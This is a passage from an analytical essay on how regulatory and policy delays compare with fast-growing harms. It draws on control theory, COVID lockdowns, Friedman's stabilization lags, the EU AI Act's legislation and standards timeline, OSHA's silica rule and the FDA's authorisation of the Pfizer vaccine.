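where x′ is the rate at which the harm was changing and c is the share of that change the institution tries to offset. Hwang and Hwang proved that the longest tolerable delay then rises from aτ = 1 to aτ = 1 + c. The share c has to stay below 1, because otherwise each correction changes the trend by at least as much as the change that prompted it, which calls for another correction just as large. So the limit is just under 2, or about 2.9 doubling times. The drone city's two-year delay has an aτ of 1.39, so a city that also followed the trend could in principle bring its fleet under control.

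### A safety margin, and lockdowns

Both limits assume that the institution knows exactly how fast the harm grows and how well its own measures work. Governments fighting COVID-19 in early 2020 knew neither. Published estimates of how much a lockdown reduced the spread of the virus ranged from 10% to 80%.

In *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, Casella (2020) calculated that a government that wanted some margin for error could tolerate a delay of at most 0.225 doubling times, less than a sixth of the 1.44 limit. He fitted a simple model to the outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the UK. Cases were doubling every 4.3 to 5.8 days just before the full lockdowns took effect, and a change in the spread of the virus took 9 to 12 days to show up in the reports. The delay was therefore 1.7 to 2.8 doubling times, which exceeds even the 1.44 limit.

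Applied to the four speeds from the growth models, the limits are:

| Doubling time of the harm | Acting on its size | Acting on the trend too | Casella's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 34 years | 68 years | 5 years |
| 2.6 years | 3.8 years | 7.6 years | 7 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 35 months | 12 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 9 weeks | 17 weeks | 9 days |

The last column is probably the most realistic for a new kind of harm, because nobody will have measured how well the available responses work. But that column is based on a standard engineering rule of thumb about safety margins, and an institution willing to take more risk could accept more delay. Casella also notes that no theorem he could apply directly rules out a cleverer policy that escapes these limits.

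The lockdowns worked despite the delay. Casella distinguishes between mitigation, which lets an epidemic continue at a level hospitals can handle, and suppression, which tries to end it. Mitigation, like holding the fleet at 10,000 drones, needs constant small adjustments, which the delay makes unreliable. A lockdown changes the growth rate itself. If it is strict enough to turn growth into decline and stays in place, out-of-date figures no longer matter much.

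But a government using such a blunt measure has to start early. Active cases peaked at eight times their level at the start of lockdown in Italy, and at ten times in France. A government that waits until its intensive care wards are a quarter full may therefore have waited too long. The measure also has to be strong enough. The British lockdown barely was, and new cases levelled off instead of falling quickly.

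A regulator facing a fast-growing harm has a similar choice. Even when it is too slow to steer the activity causing the harm, it can stop that activity with a ban or a moratorium. But this also stops whatever was useful about the activity, and the regulator may have to act before the harm looks serious enough to justify stopping it.

### Late economic policy

Economists have argued about late corrections since the 1940s. In 1953 Friedman formalized his earlier warning about late stimulus. In *The Importance of Stable Money*, Bordo and Schwartz (1987) recount his argument that a policy may make the economy less stable if it doesn't match the disturbance in both timing and size.

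The reasoning uses the variance, a standard measure of how widely something swings. Let σ_E be the typical size of the economy's own swings and σ_P the typical size of the swings that policy adds. Policy makes the economy steadier only if the correlation r between the two satisfies

r < −σ_P / (2σ_E).

A perfectly timed policy always pushes against the economy's swings, so r, the correlation between the two, is −1. A policy that swings as widely as the economy reduces the variance only if r is below −0.5. If its timing is no better than chance, r is zero and it doubles the variance. A policy half as strong helps if r is below −0.25, so an institution with poor timing does less damage if it acts gently. *Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?* calls this analysis his most important contribution to the subject and notes that it has attracted relatively little attention since 1976.

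Bill Phillips, best known for the curve linking unemployment and wage growth, had trained as an electrical engineer. According to *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020), his papers of 1954 and 1957 applied engineers' feedback rules to a model economy, in which a policymaker could respond to the size of the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. He too found that a policy too strong for the lags involved could itself cause cycles, and that responding to the rate of change helped to damp them.

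These results come from models, and the historical evidence is mixed. Bordo and Schwartz, who favoured fixed rules, summarise simulations comparing actual policy with a rule that the money supply should grow at a constant rate. The rule would have done better between the world wars. Most studies found that officials' judgement did better than the rule from the Second World War to the mid-1960s. In a study of nine industrial countries from the late 1960s to the late 1970s, the rule again did better.

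Cooper and Fischer (1972), in *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, disagreed with Friedman about what long lags imply. In their model, the best response was stronger when lags were longer, and weaker only when lags were unpredictable. Unpredictability mostly reduced the value of responding to the trend, because it made a recent change an even less reliable guide than the current level. A weak response always did some good, however long the lags were.

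Cooper and Fischer assumed an economy in which disturbances fade without any policy, so a government that does too little only slows recovery. That reassurance does not apply to a harm that grows by itself, because the response has to be stronger than the growth rate *a* just to keep up. Friedman's advice to act gently fails here for the same reason.

Forecasting could compensate for the delay. Friedman observed that an accurate forecast could make the recognition lag negative, because the government would act before the trouble started. He thought economic forecasters' record was too poor to rely on. Steady exponential growth is easier to predict than a recession, so a regulator might do better, at least until the growth rate changed.

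### Courts that fill up

The delay in these models stays the same however much work there is. A court or agency with a fixed staff gets slower as its caseload grows, and most of the slowdown comes near the end. Suppose a judge can decide μ cases a year and λ new ones arrive. If cases arrive at random and vary randomly in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from filing to decision as

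1 / (μ − λ).

If a judge can decide 100 cases a year and receives 80, a case takes an average of 18 days from filing to decision. With 95 cases the average is 73 days, and with 99 it is a year. The judge works at the same speed throughout but has fewer free days in which to catch up after a busy spell or a long trial.

If the caseload instead doubles every year, starting from 80, it reaches the judge's capacity of 100 cases a year when 80 × 2^t = 100, or t = 0.32 years, just under four months. At 3% growth, that would take seven and a half years. Past that point the formula no longer applies, because cases arrive faster than the judge can decide them and the backlog keeps growing. After two years about 150 cases are waiting, or a year and a half of work. After three years there are about 510, more than five years of work.

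If the court's job is to correct a harm that also doubles every year, the limit of 1.44 doubling times is 1.44 years. The court's average wait starts at 18 days, far below that limit, but the wait alone exceeds it shortly before the end of the second year. Under prior approval, the harm could not begin until approval was given.

Caseloads may well grow more slowly than the economy, because one ruling can settle thousands of similar disputes and companies that know how a court will decide often don't go to court. If the caseload does keep doubling every year, a court with one judge can hire a second and reach capacity only a year later. Delaying that by another year takes two more judges. To keep waiting times where they are, the court would have to double its number of judges every year.

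## The EU AI Act and its technical standards, 2021 to 2028

The European Union spent more than three years passing its main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. The last of the Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply in August 2028, more than seven years after the first proposal. The same institutions acted more quickly in 2026, when they amended the Act in eight months.

### From proposal to law

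The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft regulated AI systems according to their use. It would ban a few uses, impose strict duties on high-risk ones such as hiring and law enforcement, and impose few or no duties on most others. The Council, where national governments sit, and the elected European Parliament then had to agree to the draft. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and a Council of the EU press release (2022) called it "a delicate balance".

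OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. A chatbot can write a poem, a computer program or a rejection letter to a job applicant, so it fits badly into a law organised by use. The Council had already noticed such general-purpose AI. *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023), by the Parliament's research service, EPRS, reports that the Council wanted to impose some requirements through implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts later.

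Parliament wanted more in the law itself. On 27 April 2023, after months of negotiation, its political groups agreed that systems such as ChatGPT should meet extra requirements before going on the market, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position*. Some members favoured a separate law. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. It reached a political agreement with the Council on 9 December 2023, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The final text is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

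The slow pace had one advantage. Parliament and the Council agree fastest when they settle a law at first reading, which took an average of 17 months in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, according to EPRS. At that speed, they would have finished the AI Act in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and would then have had to reopen it.

The rules apply in stages. After the 2026 amendment, the main dates are:

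| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement against those developers |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software (originally August 2026) |
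| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

### Why the law depended on standards

Under the Act, software that ranks job applicants, for example, has to be accurate and robust, and people have to be able to oversee it. The Act doesn't specify which tests would prove this, but leaves them to harmonised standards, which the Commission requested in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

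A harmonised standard gets its legal force in several steps. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, and a committee of experts writes a draft. National standards bodies then collect comments and vote on the draft in a public enquiry. A second, formal vote normally follows before publication. The Commission then checks the published standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

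Once a standard is cited, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law, which the European Commission says shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If the company has followed the standard, a regulator who thinks its hiring software breaks the law has to prove it. A company can also comply without a standard, but building its own case is more complicated and expensive.

The Commission could not simply borrow the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) existing standard for managing AI within a company, because its goals and definitions don't match the Act's. Another difficulty, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025) by the law firm CMS, is that compliance with the Act is compulsory, so the experts who write its standards are also working out in practice what the law demands. Many other technical standards exist to make products work together, as in video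 encoding, and companies can usually choose whether to use them.

### The committee that missed its deadlines

CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission formally asked for standards in May 2023, seven months before the political agreement on the Act. Starting early could save time, but it meant writing standards for an unfinished law. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with a new one based on the final text.

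The first request set a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. The second moved the deadline to August 2026, according to *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a JTC 21 presentation circulated by the Council of the EU. The original deadline would have given companies 15 months to apply the standards before their high-risk duties began, but the new one fell in the same month those duties were due to begin.

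According to the presentation, the delays came from technical complexity, the need for consensus among participants from more than 20 countries, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert, adds that the Commission was asking for standards in areas with no established practice to write down. He also shows that standards in other fields run late. The revision of the European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade, and most makers of connected radio equipment had to plan for expensive outside assessments until their cybersecurity standards were ready in 2025.

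The original deadline was ambitious. ISO says its standards usually take about three years from first proposal to publication, and the Commission had given JTC 21 less than two.

### Speed against consensus

On 30 September 2025 the Technical Boards that supervise CEN and CENELEC put off new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Two weeks later they adopted a package of measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments". If a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next edition. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter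 of 2026.

Within ten days, the leaders of several standards projects asked for the consensus process back. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that they objected to handing the drafts to handpicked experts, which they said broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was temporary and that the public enquiry remained open to everyone. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), for which the trade union body ETUC provides the secretariat, reports that the committee's chair took the objections into account in a plan for carrying out the measures.

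The objectors' case is stronger here than it would be for an ordinary standard. Publishing early and correcting later does little harm when nobody has to rely on the first edition, but once the Commission cites an AI standard, a company that follows it enjoys the presumption of conformity even if the standard is flawed. The Commission checks each standard before citing it, which offers some protection. Waiting for full consensus also has a drawback, since lawmakers later used the missing standards as a reason to postpone the duties.

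The first finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, which means how a provider controls and documents its AI systems from development onwards. Its working group had unanimously agreed on the text by 14 October 2025, the day the Technical Boards began their meeting. The standard therefore does not settle the argument, because the small drafting group can't have brought about that agreement.

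The Commission has cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October under Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Companies that follow it are now presumed to comply with the Act's rules on quality management, but not with its other rules.

The standard took exactly a year to go from a unanimous draft to legal effect. The public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026, adoption followed almost six months later, and citation took another three months. The whole process took about 41 months from the Commission's request in May 2023.

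The other standards were still in development in October 2026, according to the timeline *AI Act* (2025), which EPRS updated that month. If a draft agreed in December 2026 moved as fast as EN 18286, it would take legal effect in December 2027, when the first high-risk duties begin. In November 2025 the committee still had no working draft on datasets or bias, and expected the first ones that December. It had also approved work on a guide to what the missing standards would contain, so that companies could start preparing.

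How the committee reaches its decisions remains contentious. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, announced a request for the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the standards were late, as was the designation of the national authorities that would supervise the high-risk rules. Finishing the standards on time would therefore have removed only one of the obstacles.

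Under the Commission's first proposal, high-risk duties would begin automatically six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The law firm MoFo's analysis, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, noted that the full set of standards might not be ready before December 2026. On that timing, the duties for hiring software would have begun six months later, around June 2027.

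Tying the start of the duties to the completion of the standards would have rewarded quick work, but it would also have given an expert committee influence over when a law took effect. The EU's data protection bodies warned against making core duties depend too heavily on the arrival of standards, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Parliament and the Council dropped the link and kept the two final dates. This gave companies certainty, but the duties will no longer start sooner if the standards are finished early.

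Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). They were published on 24 July. EU laws normally enter into force on the twentieth day after publication, as the AI Act did, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on the third day, 27 July, "as a matter of urgency". The original high-risk duties would have started six days later.

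The Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, while the original Act took 1,198, almost five times as long. But the Omnibus was easier to pass quickly because it mainly moved dates in an existing law. It also faced a deadline, which the original Act did not. Everyone knew that without a decision by 2 August, companies would face duties that the EU was not ready to supervise.

The speed also drew criticism. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, from a group of experts and organisations, called the Omnibus "procedurally deeply flawed". It said the Commission had gone far beyond the technical changes it claimed to be making and had not followed basic democratic procedures.

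One part of the Omnibus created a new obligation quickly. Parliament proposed a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the ban was not in the Commission's draft and was added during the final negotiations in spring 2026. It has applied since 2 December. The EU went from an idea to a binding rule in well under a year, though it was already negotiating a bill that could include the ban, and few people would defend the harm.

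### Where the years went

The Act's history can be divided into the four lags. For general-purpose models, the count below starts with ChatGPT's release and treats the deal between Parliament's groups as the moment of recognition, which is a rough choice because the Council was already working on such models. For high-risk systems, the count starts with the Commission's proposal because nobody can name the day when automated hiring or credit scoring became a problem.

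| Lag | General-purpose models | Stand-alone high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 5 months | Over by April 2021, start unknown |
| Decision | 15 months | 39 months |
| Implementation | 24 months, until enforcement began | 40 months |
| Effect | Began in August 2026 | Begins in December 2027 |
| Total before the effect lag | 44 months | 79 months, plus recognition |

Even if Parliament and the Council had agreed on the high-risk rules in a day, companies would have had more than three years before the rules applied. The Omnibus added 16 of the 40 months of implementation. The high-risk rules require a check of each system before it goes on the market, which is a form of prior approval, but until December 2027 this requirement will not keep any system off the market.

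Lawmakers added general-purpose models to the Act late, yet enforcement for them began 16 months before it will for hiring software. One difference is that enforcement did not depend on technical standards, which the Commission had not even requested for these models by October 2026. The Commission relies instead on a voluntary code of practice that tells developers how they can meet their duties. EPRS points out that following the code gives no presumption of conformity, so the earlier start came with less legal certainty for developers.

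It is still unclear how long the rules will take to work. Enforcement began on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That is a quick start for a new enforcer, but questioning companies doesn't yet change what they do. When national authorities ask the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, to act on a system it supervises, the office can also take up to four months to say whether it will.

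For high-risk systems, the effect lag could be long. A company that has sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In an economy that doubled every year, exempt copies could soon outnumber all the systems in use at the deadline. But rapid progress would also lead companies to redesign their systems more often and lose the exemption sooner.

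### Ordinary laws and ordinary standards

The AI Act took 38 months from proposal to signature, which was slow by the EU's own standards. Parliament and the Council agreed it at first reading, and laws agreed at that stage took 17 months on average. Laws that went to a second reading averaged 39 months. These averages had barely changed from the previous parliamentary term, when they were 18 and 39 months. They cover only completed laws, so proposals that never passed don't raise them.

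An American average would not be comparable. A bill that has not passed lapses when the two-year Congress ends, so no successful bill can take much more than two years from introduction to enactment. The average would look short because it would leave out the years supporters spent on earlier versions. Legislatures can pass emergency laws within days, though they seldom do.

The table shows how much an economy would grow during each of these processes at three of the four speeds from the growth models. At the fourth speed, a doubling every six weeks, the economy would double almost six times even during the Omnibus. The average durations end when lawmakers finish a law or ISO publishes a standard, while the durations in the last three rows end when the rules apply or enforcement begins.

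| Process | Duration | Growth at 3% a year | Growth at 30% a year | Growth with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Omnibus | 8 months | 1.02-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Average EU law, first reading | 17 months | 1.04-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Typical ISO standard | 3 years | 1.09-fold | 2.2-fold | 8-fold |
| Average EU law, second reading | 39 months | 1.10-fold | 2.3-fold | 9.5-fold |
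| AI Act, general-purpose models | 44 months | 1.11-fold | 2.6-fold | 13-fold |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 6.6 years | 1.22-fold | 5.7-fold | 98-fold |
| AI Act, high-risk AI inside products | 7.3 years | 1.24-fold | 6.8-fold | 155-fold |

At today's growth rate, the economy grows by only about a quarter during even the slowest of these processes. With yearly doubling, rules written for 1,000 hiring systems would first apply when there were about 98,000.

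Seventeen months is also the limit for correcting a harm that doubles every year. The average EU law takes at least that long to pass, which leaves no time to implement it. But where a legislature has already delegated power to a regulator, only the regulator has to act within that limit.

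## US regulators: workplace safety rules and the pandemic vaccines

In the United States, Congress often passes a broad law and leaves a federal agency to write the detailed rules. This keeps most decisions out of the legislature, but agencies work at very different speeds. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, took an average of seven years and nine months to issue a major standard between 1981 and 2010. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may be sold, authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, three weeks after the manufacturer applied.

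### Nearly eight years for a workplace standard

The OSHA figure comes from *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO timed all 58 standards that OSHA finished in those 30 years and considered significant. It measured from the date OSHA publicly announced that it was working on a standard to the date the final rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The quickest standard took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolding at building sites, took 19 years.

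On average, OSHA took about 54 of the 93 months to publish a proposal and the other 39 to make the rule final. The count leaves out the time before OSHA took up a hazard and the time employers had to comply once the rule was final. It also leaves out standards that OSHA had not finished, including one on silica dust that it had been working on since 1997.

OSHA is slow to propose rules because courts require it to show that a hazard poses a significant risk and that each affected industry can carry out and afford the remedy. Staff visit workplaces to gather evidence, but generally only those whose owners let them in. They could send out a survey, but designing it and getting White House approval takes at least a year. If a rule would significantly burden small businesses, consulting a panel of their representatives adds about eight months.

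Officials and outside experts also told GAO that priorities kept changing because the head of OSHA typically stays about three years. In the late 1990s, the standards office had nearly 50 people working on one ergonomics rule, meant to prevent strain injuries. A normal team has five, so other standards had to wait.

Courts also hold OSHA to a stricter test than most agencies. They usually uphold a federal rule unless it is arbitrary or capricious, but an OSHA standard needs "substantial evidence" behind it. The fastest of the 58 standards set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once. A court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not demonstrated the risk from each substance separately. The ergonomics rule went from proposal to final version in a year, and Congress cancelled it within months. GAO lists only these two standards as wholly invalidated. Both were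 unusually broad as well as unusually fast, so speed may not be why they were invalidated.

Most of the extra procedures date from 1980 or later, but OSHA did not slow down steadily after that. Its standards took an average of 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. Silverstein (2012), in *Time Takes Its Toll*, told a Senate committee that OSHA had adopted earlier rules on asbestos, lead, arsenic and cotton dust within one to four years. He was a former OSHA official arguing for faster rules, and he picked these examples rather than giving an average.

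GAO looked at two other agencies and concluded that their legal powers differed too much from OSHA's for OSHA to copy them, but the differences help explain OSHA's delay. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a list of 187 air pollutants to regulate, and the EPA does not have to prove again that each one is dangerous. The Mine Safety and Health Administration covers one industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year, so its staff already know the workplaces they write rules for.

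### Silica dust, 1971 to 2021

Workers breathe in silica dust when they cut or grind stone, brick and concrete. The dust causes lung cancer and silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. The history below combines OSHA's 2013 proposed rule, *Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica*, with the chronology *Rulemaking history and timeline*. Limits are in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

| Date | Stage |
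|---|---|
| 1971 | OSHA adopts existing limits, roughly 100 in general industry and 250 in construction |
| 1974 | The government's workplace research institute, NIOSH, recommends 50; OSHA invites comments but takes it no further |
| 1992 | The ruling on air contaminants ends a plan to cut the construction limit to 100 |
| 1997 | OSHA puts a silica rule on its published agenda |
| 2003 | A small-business panel reviews a draft |
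| January 2010 | Outside scientists finish reviewing the health evidence |
| February 2011 to August 2013 | The White House budget office reviews the proposal |
| September 2013 | OSHA publishes the proposal |
| March and April 2014 | OSHA holds 14 days of public hearings |
| March 2016 | OSHA issues the final rule, with a limit of 50 |
| September 2017 to June 2021 | Enforcement begins in stages |

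The final limit is essentially the one NIOSH had recommended 41 years earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2018). The recognition lag was therefore over by 1974, and nearly all the delay after that was decision lag. OSHA was not working on silica that whole time, but even counting only from 1997, when it made a lasting commitment to a new rule, the process took more than 18 years.

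The public part, from proposal to final rule, took two and a half years, less than OSHA's average. The White House review took 921 days, according to Safety+Health's *Washington Update*, although the limit was 90. Celeste Monforton, a public health lecturer who had followed the rule for years, told the magazine that nobody seemed able to explain what had happened during the review. AI tools that draft regulations, which a later section covers, would not have shortened the review.

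OSHA estimated that the rule would eventually prevent 642 deaths a year. Industry groups called the rule unnecessary because annual deaths from silicosis had fallen by nearly 90% between 1968 and 2010 under the old limits. The CDC said deaths fell partly because fewer people worked in mining and other heavy industry, and partly because many of the early deaths came from exposure before 1971. Whatever the cause, the harm was declining, and a 41-year delay would have been far worse if it had been doubling.

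Hydraulic fracturing, which extracts oil and gas by pumping water and sand into rock, exposes workers to silica from the sand, and its use grew during the delay. OSHA had already finished its main economic analysis when it identified the industry as one the rule would affect.

OSHA and some states acted before the new rule. From 1996 OSHA ran inspection campaigns under the old limits, and the share of construction samples at three or more times the limit fell from 24% in 1997–2002 to 14% in 2003–2009. New Jersey banned dry cutting and grinding of masonry in 2004, and California issued a standard for such work in 2008.

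### Has American rulemaking slowed in general?

Since about 1990, legal scholars have argued that requirements added by courts, presidents and Congress since the mid-1970s have "ossified" federal rulemaking. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, tested this claim on the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and protects endangered species. They collected every rule the department proposed through the normal public-comment process from 1950 to 1990.

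Before 1976, the department finished about 90% of its rules within a year of proposing them. Afterwards, it finished 65% within a year and 90% within two years, and fewer than 1% took five years or more. The share of proposed rules that the department completed hardly changed, from 89% to 88%.

Agencies used some of the added time to explain their rules better. The National Park Service's average final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency now had to answer the public's comments. In 1959 it could respond to them just by stating that it had considered "all relevant matters presented".

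Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, studied all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. They found little support for ossification, and some sign that procedural requirements speed rules up at first. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes an even earlier study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took, so the silica review looks like an outlier. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders and found that state agencies also issue many rules.

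A reply, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, argues that researchers should ask people who know what each agency is supposed to achieve, and that many of those people consider the delays a serious problem. A bigger weakness is that the Yackees, as they acknowledge, measured time from a rule's proposal. By that measure, the silica rule took two and a half years. They also could not count rules that an agency never proposed because it expected opposition.

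Both sets of findings can be right, because they mostly describe different kinds of rule. An agency can change the fishing season in a wildlife refuge within months. A rule that needs new science and imposes large costs on many industries can take a decade, and a rule for a new, fast-growing industry would probably be closer to this second kind.

### Emergency rules and the courts

For urgent hazards, OSHA can act faster by issuing an emergency standard, which binds employers as soon as it appears in the Federal Register, without prior consultation. The agency has to show that workers face "grave danger" and that the standard is necessary to protect them. It then has six months to replace the emergency standard with a permanent one, which is hard because a permanent standard normally takes years.

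OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down five of them at least in part. The last one lowered the asbestos limit. OSHA estimated that six months of the lower limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but a court found the projection too uncertain and thought better enforcement of the old limit could achieve much the same result. OSHA then issued no emergency standards for 38 years.

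The test can also be harder for an agency to meet when companies reduce a danger themselves. In 2006 campaigners asked for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavouring linked to severe lung disease in popcorn factories. OSHA officials told GAO that they could probably have proved the danger. But manufacturers had quickly improved ventilation and switched ingredients, which made it harder to prove that a standard was necessary. The mine safety agency has similar emergency powers and had used them five times since 1987 without a legal challenge.

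During the pandemic, OSHA began issuing emergency standards again. It issued one for health care workplaces in June 2021, and on 9 September President Biden announced a much broader one. Companies with at least 100 employees would have to make sure that their workers either were vaccinated or took a weekly test and wore a mask. OSHA published the rule, which covered about 84 million people, on 5 November, 57 days after the announcement.

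A federal appeals court suspended the rule the next day. Another lifted the suspension on 17 December, and on 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court suspended the rule again by six votes to three. The majority held that Congress had authorised OSHA to regulate workplace dangers, and that COVID-19 was a danger people faced everywhere. The dissenting judges said the law covers any grave danger at work, even if people also face it at home. OSHA withdrew the emergency rule two weeks later.

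On the same day, the Court let the government require vaccination for staff at hospitals and clinics that take federal health insurance money. A different agency had issued that rule, also on 5 November and without consulting the public first. Five judges accepted it because Congress had told the agency to attach health and safety conditions to the money. Both agencies had moved fast, but their rules fared differently in court because one agency's existing law fitted the pandemic better than the other's.

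The virus had also changed. OSHA wrote its rule during the Delta wave, and scientists first reported the Omicron variant three weeks after publication. By the time the Court ruled, Omicron was causing nearly all American cases and infecting many vaccinated people.

### A vaccine authorised in three weeks

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech started their main vaccine trial on 27 July and applied to the FDA on 20 November. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, and vaccination began three days later. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop in the 1960s.

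The FDA used a power that Congress created in the early 2000s. In a declared emergency, the agency can authorise a product that may be effective if the known and potential benefits outweigh the risks. This is a lower standard than full approval, which the vaccine received in August 2021, 97 days after the companies completed their application. The FDA asked for more than the legal minimum. It wanted a large trial that showed a vaccine prevented at least half of cases and that had observed half the volunteers for two months after their last dose.

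Much of the speed came from work done before the pandemic. Researchers had spent decades learning to use messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. In 2005 they found how to keep it from provoking a damaging immune reaction. Work on earlier coronaviruses had shown which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Once the new virus's genetic sequence was public, BioNTech could design candidate vaccines within weeks.

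The companies also ran stages in parallel. They tested four candidates at once, combined two trial phases that normally run in sequence, and started the main trial while still monitoring the first volunteers. Running two six-month stages in parallel takes six months instead of a year, but the company pays for the second stage even if the first fails.

Manufacturing was the most expensive example. Pfizer began making doses before it knew whether the vaccine worked, and would have had to throw them away if the trial had failed. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if the FDA authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered. For several other manufacturers, the government took on much of the risk by paying for development and factories. Starting production early removed months of implementation lag without weakening the evidence. It would make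 even more sense in a fast-growing economy, where more is lost with each month of waiting.

Finally, regulators began reviewing evidence before the application arrived. By then, FDA staff had advised on the trial's design and had manufacturing data and results from the first volunteers. The British regulator reviewed data as they came in from October and authorised the vaccine nine days before the FDA did. The FDA reanalysed the trial data itself and consulted its outside advisers in public, with the notice period that federal rules require.

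The two American agencies faced opposite incentives. A vaccine needs approval before it can be sold, so Pfizer had to supply the evidence and lost money every day until the FDA decided. But work that produced silica dust continued while OSHA deliberated, and OSHA had to find the evidence itself, often in workplaces whose owners would have to pay for the new rule.

The table applies the growth rates from earlier sections to these cases.

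| Decision | Duration | Growth at 3% a year | Growth at 30% a year | Growth with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's review of the vaccine | 21 days | 1.002-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.04-fold |
| Vaccine-or-test rule, announcement to publication | 57 days | 1.005-fold | 1.04-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Vaccine, genetic sequence to authorisation | 11 months | 1.03-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Average OSHA standard | 93 months | 1.26-fold | 7.6-fold | 215-fold |
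| Silica rule, from 1997 | 18.4 years | 1.7-fold | 125-fold | About 350,000-fold |

The last figure is only arithmetic, since an economy would run out of land and materials long before then. If the economy doubled once a year, the whole vaccine effort, including research, would fit within a single doubling.

### The time that evidence needs

The FDA's three weeks were a small part of those 11 months. The trial took 116 days from the first volunteer to the application, and no regulator could have hurried most of it, because the researchers had to wait for volunteers to catch COVID-19 in their daily lives. By the final analysis 170 had fallen ill, 162 in the half who received a placebo and eight in the half who received the vaccine, which means the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases.

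The minimum time for such evidence is roughly

T = L + E / (N · r).

L is the time before an effect can show, E is the number of cases needed, N is the number of people under observation, and r is the share of them who fall ill per year. The trial counted cases only from a week after the second dose, so L was 28 days. With about 36,500 people in the main analysis (N) and 3.8% of them falling ill per year (r), 170 cases (E) would take about 45 more days, for a total of 73. The real trial took longer because volunteers joined over several months and the FDA wanted two months of safety data.

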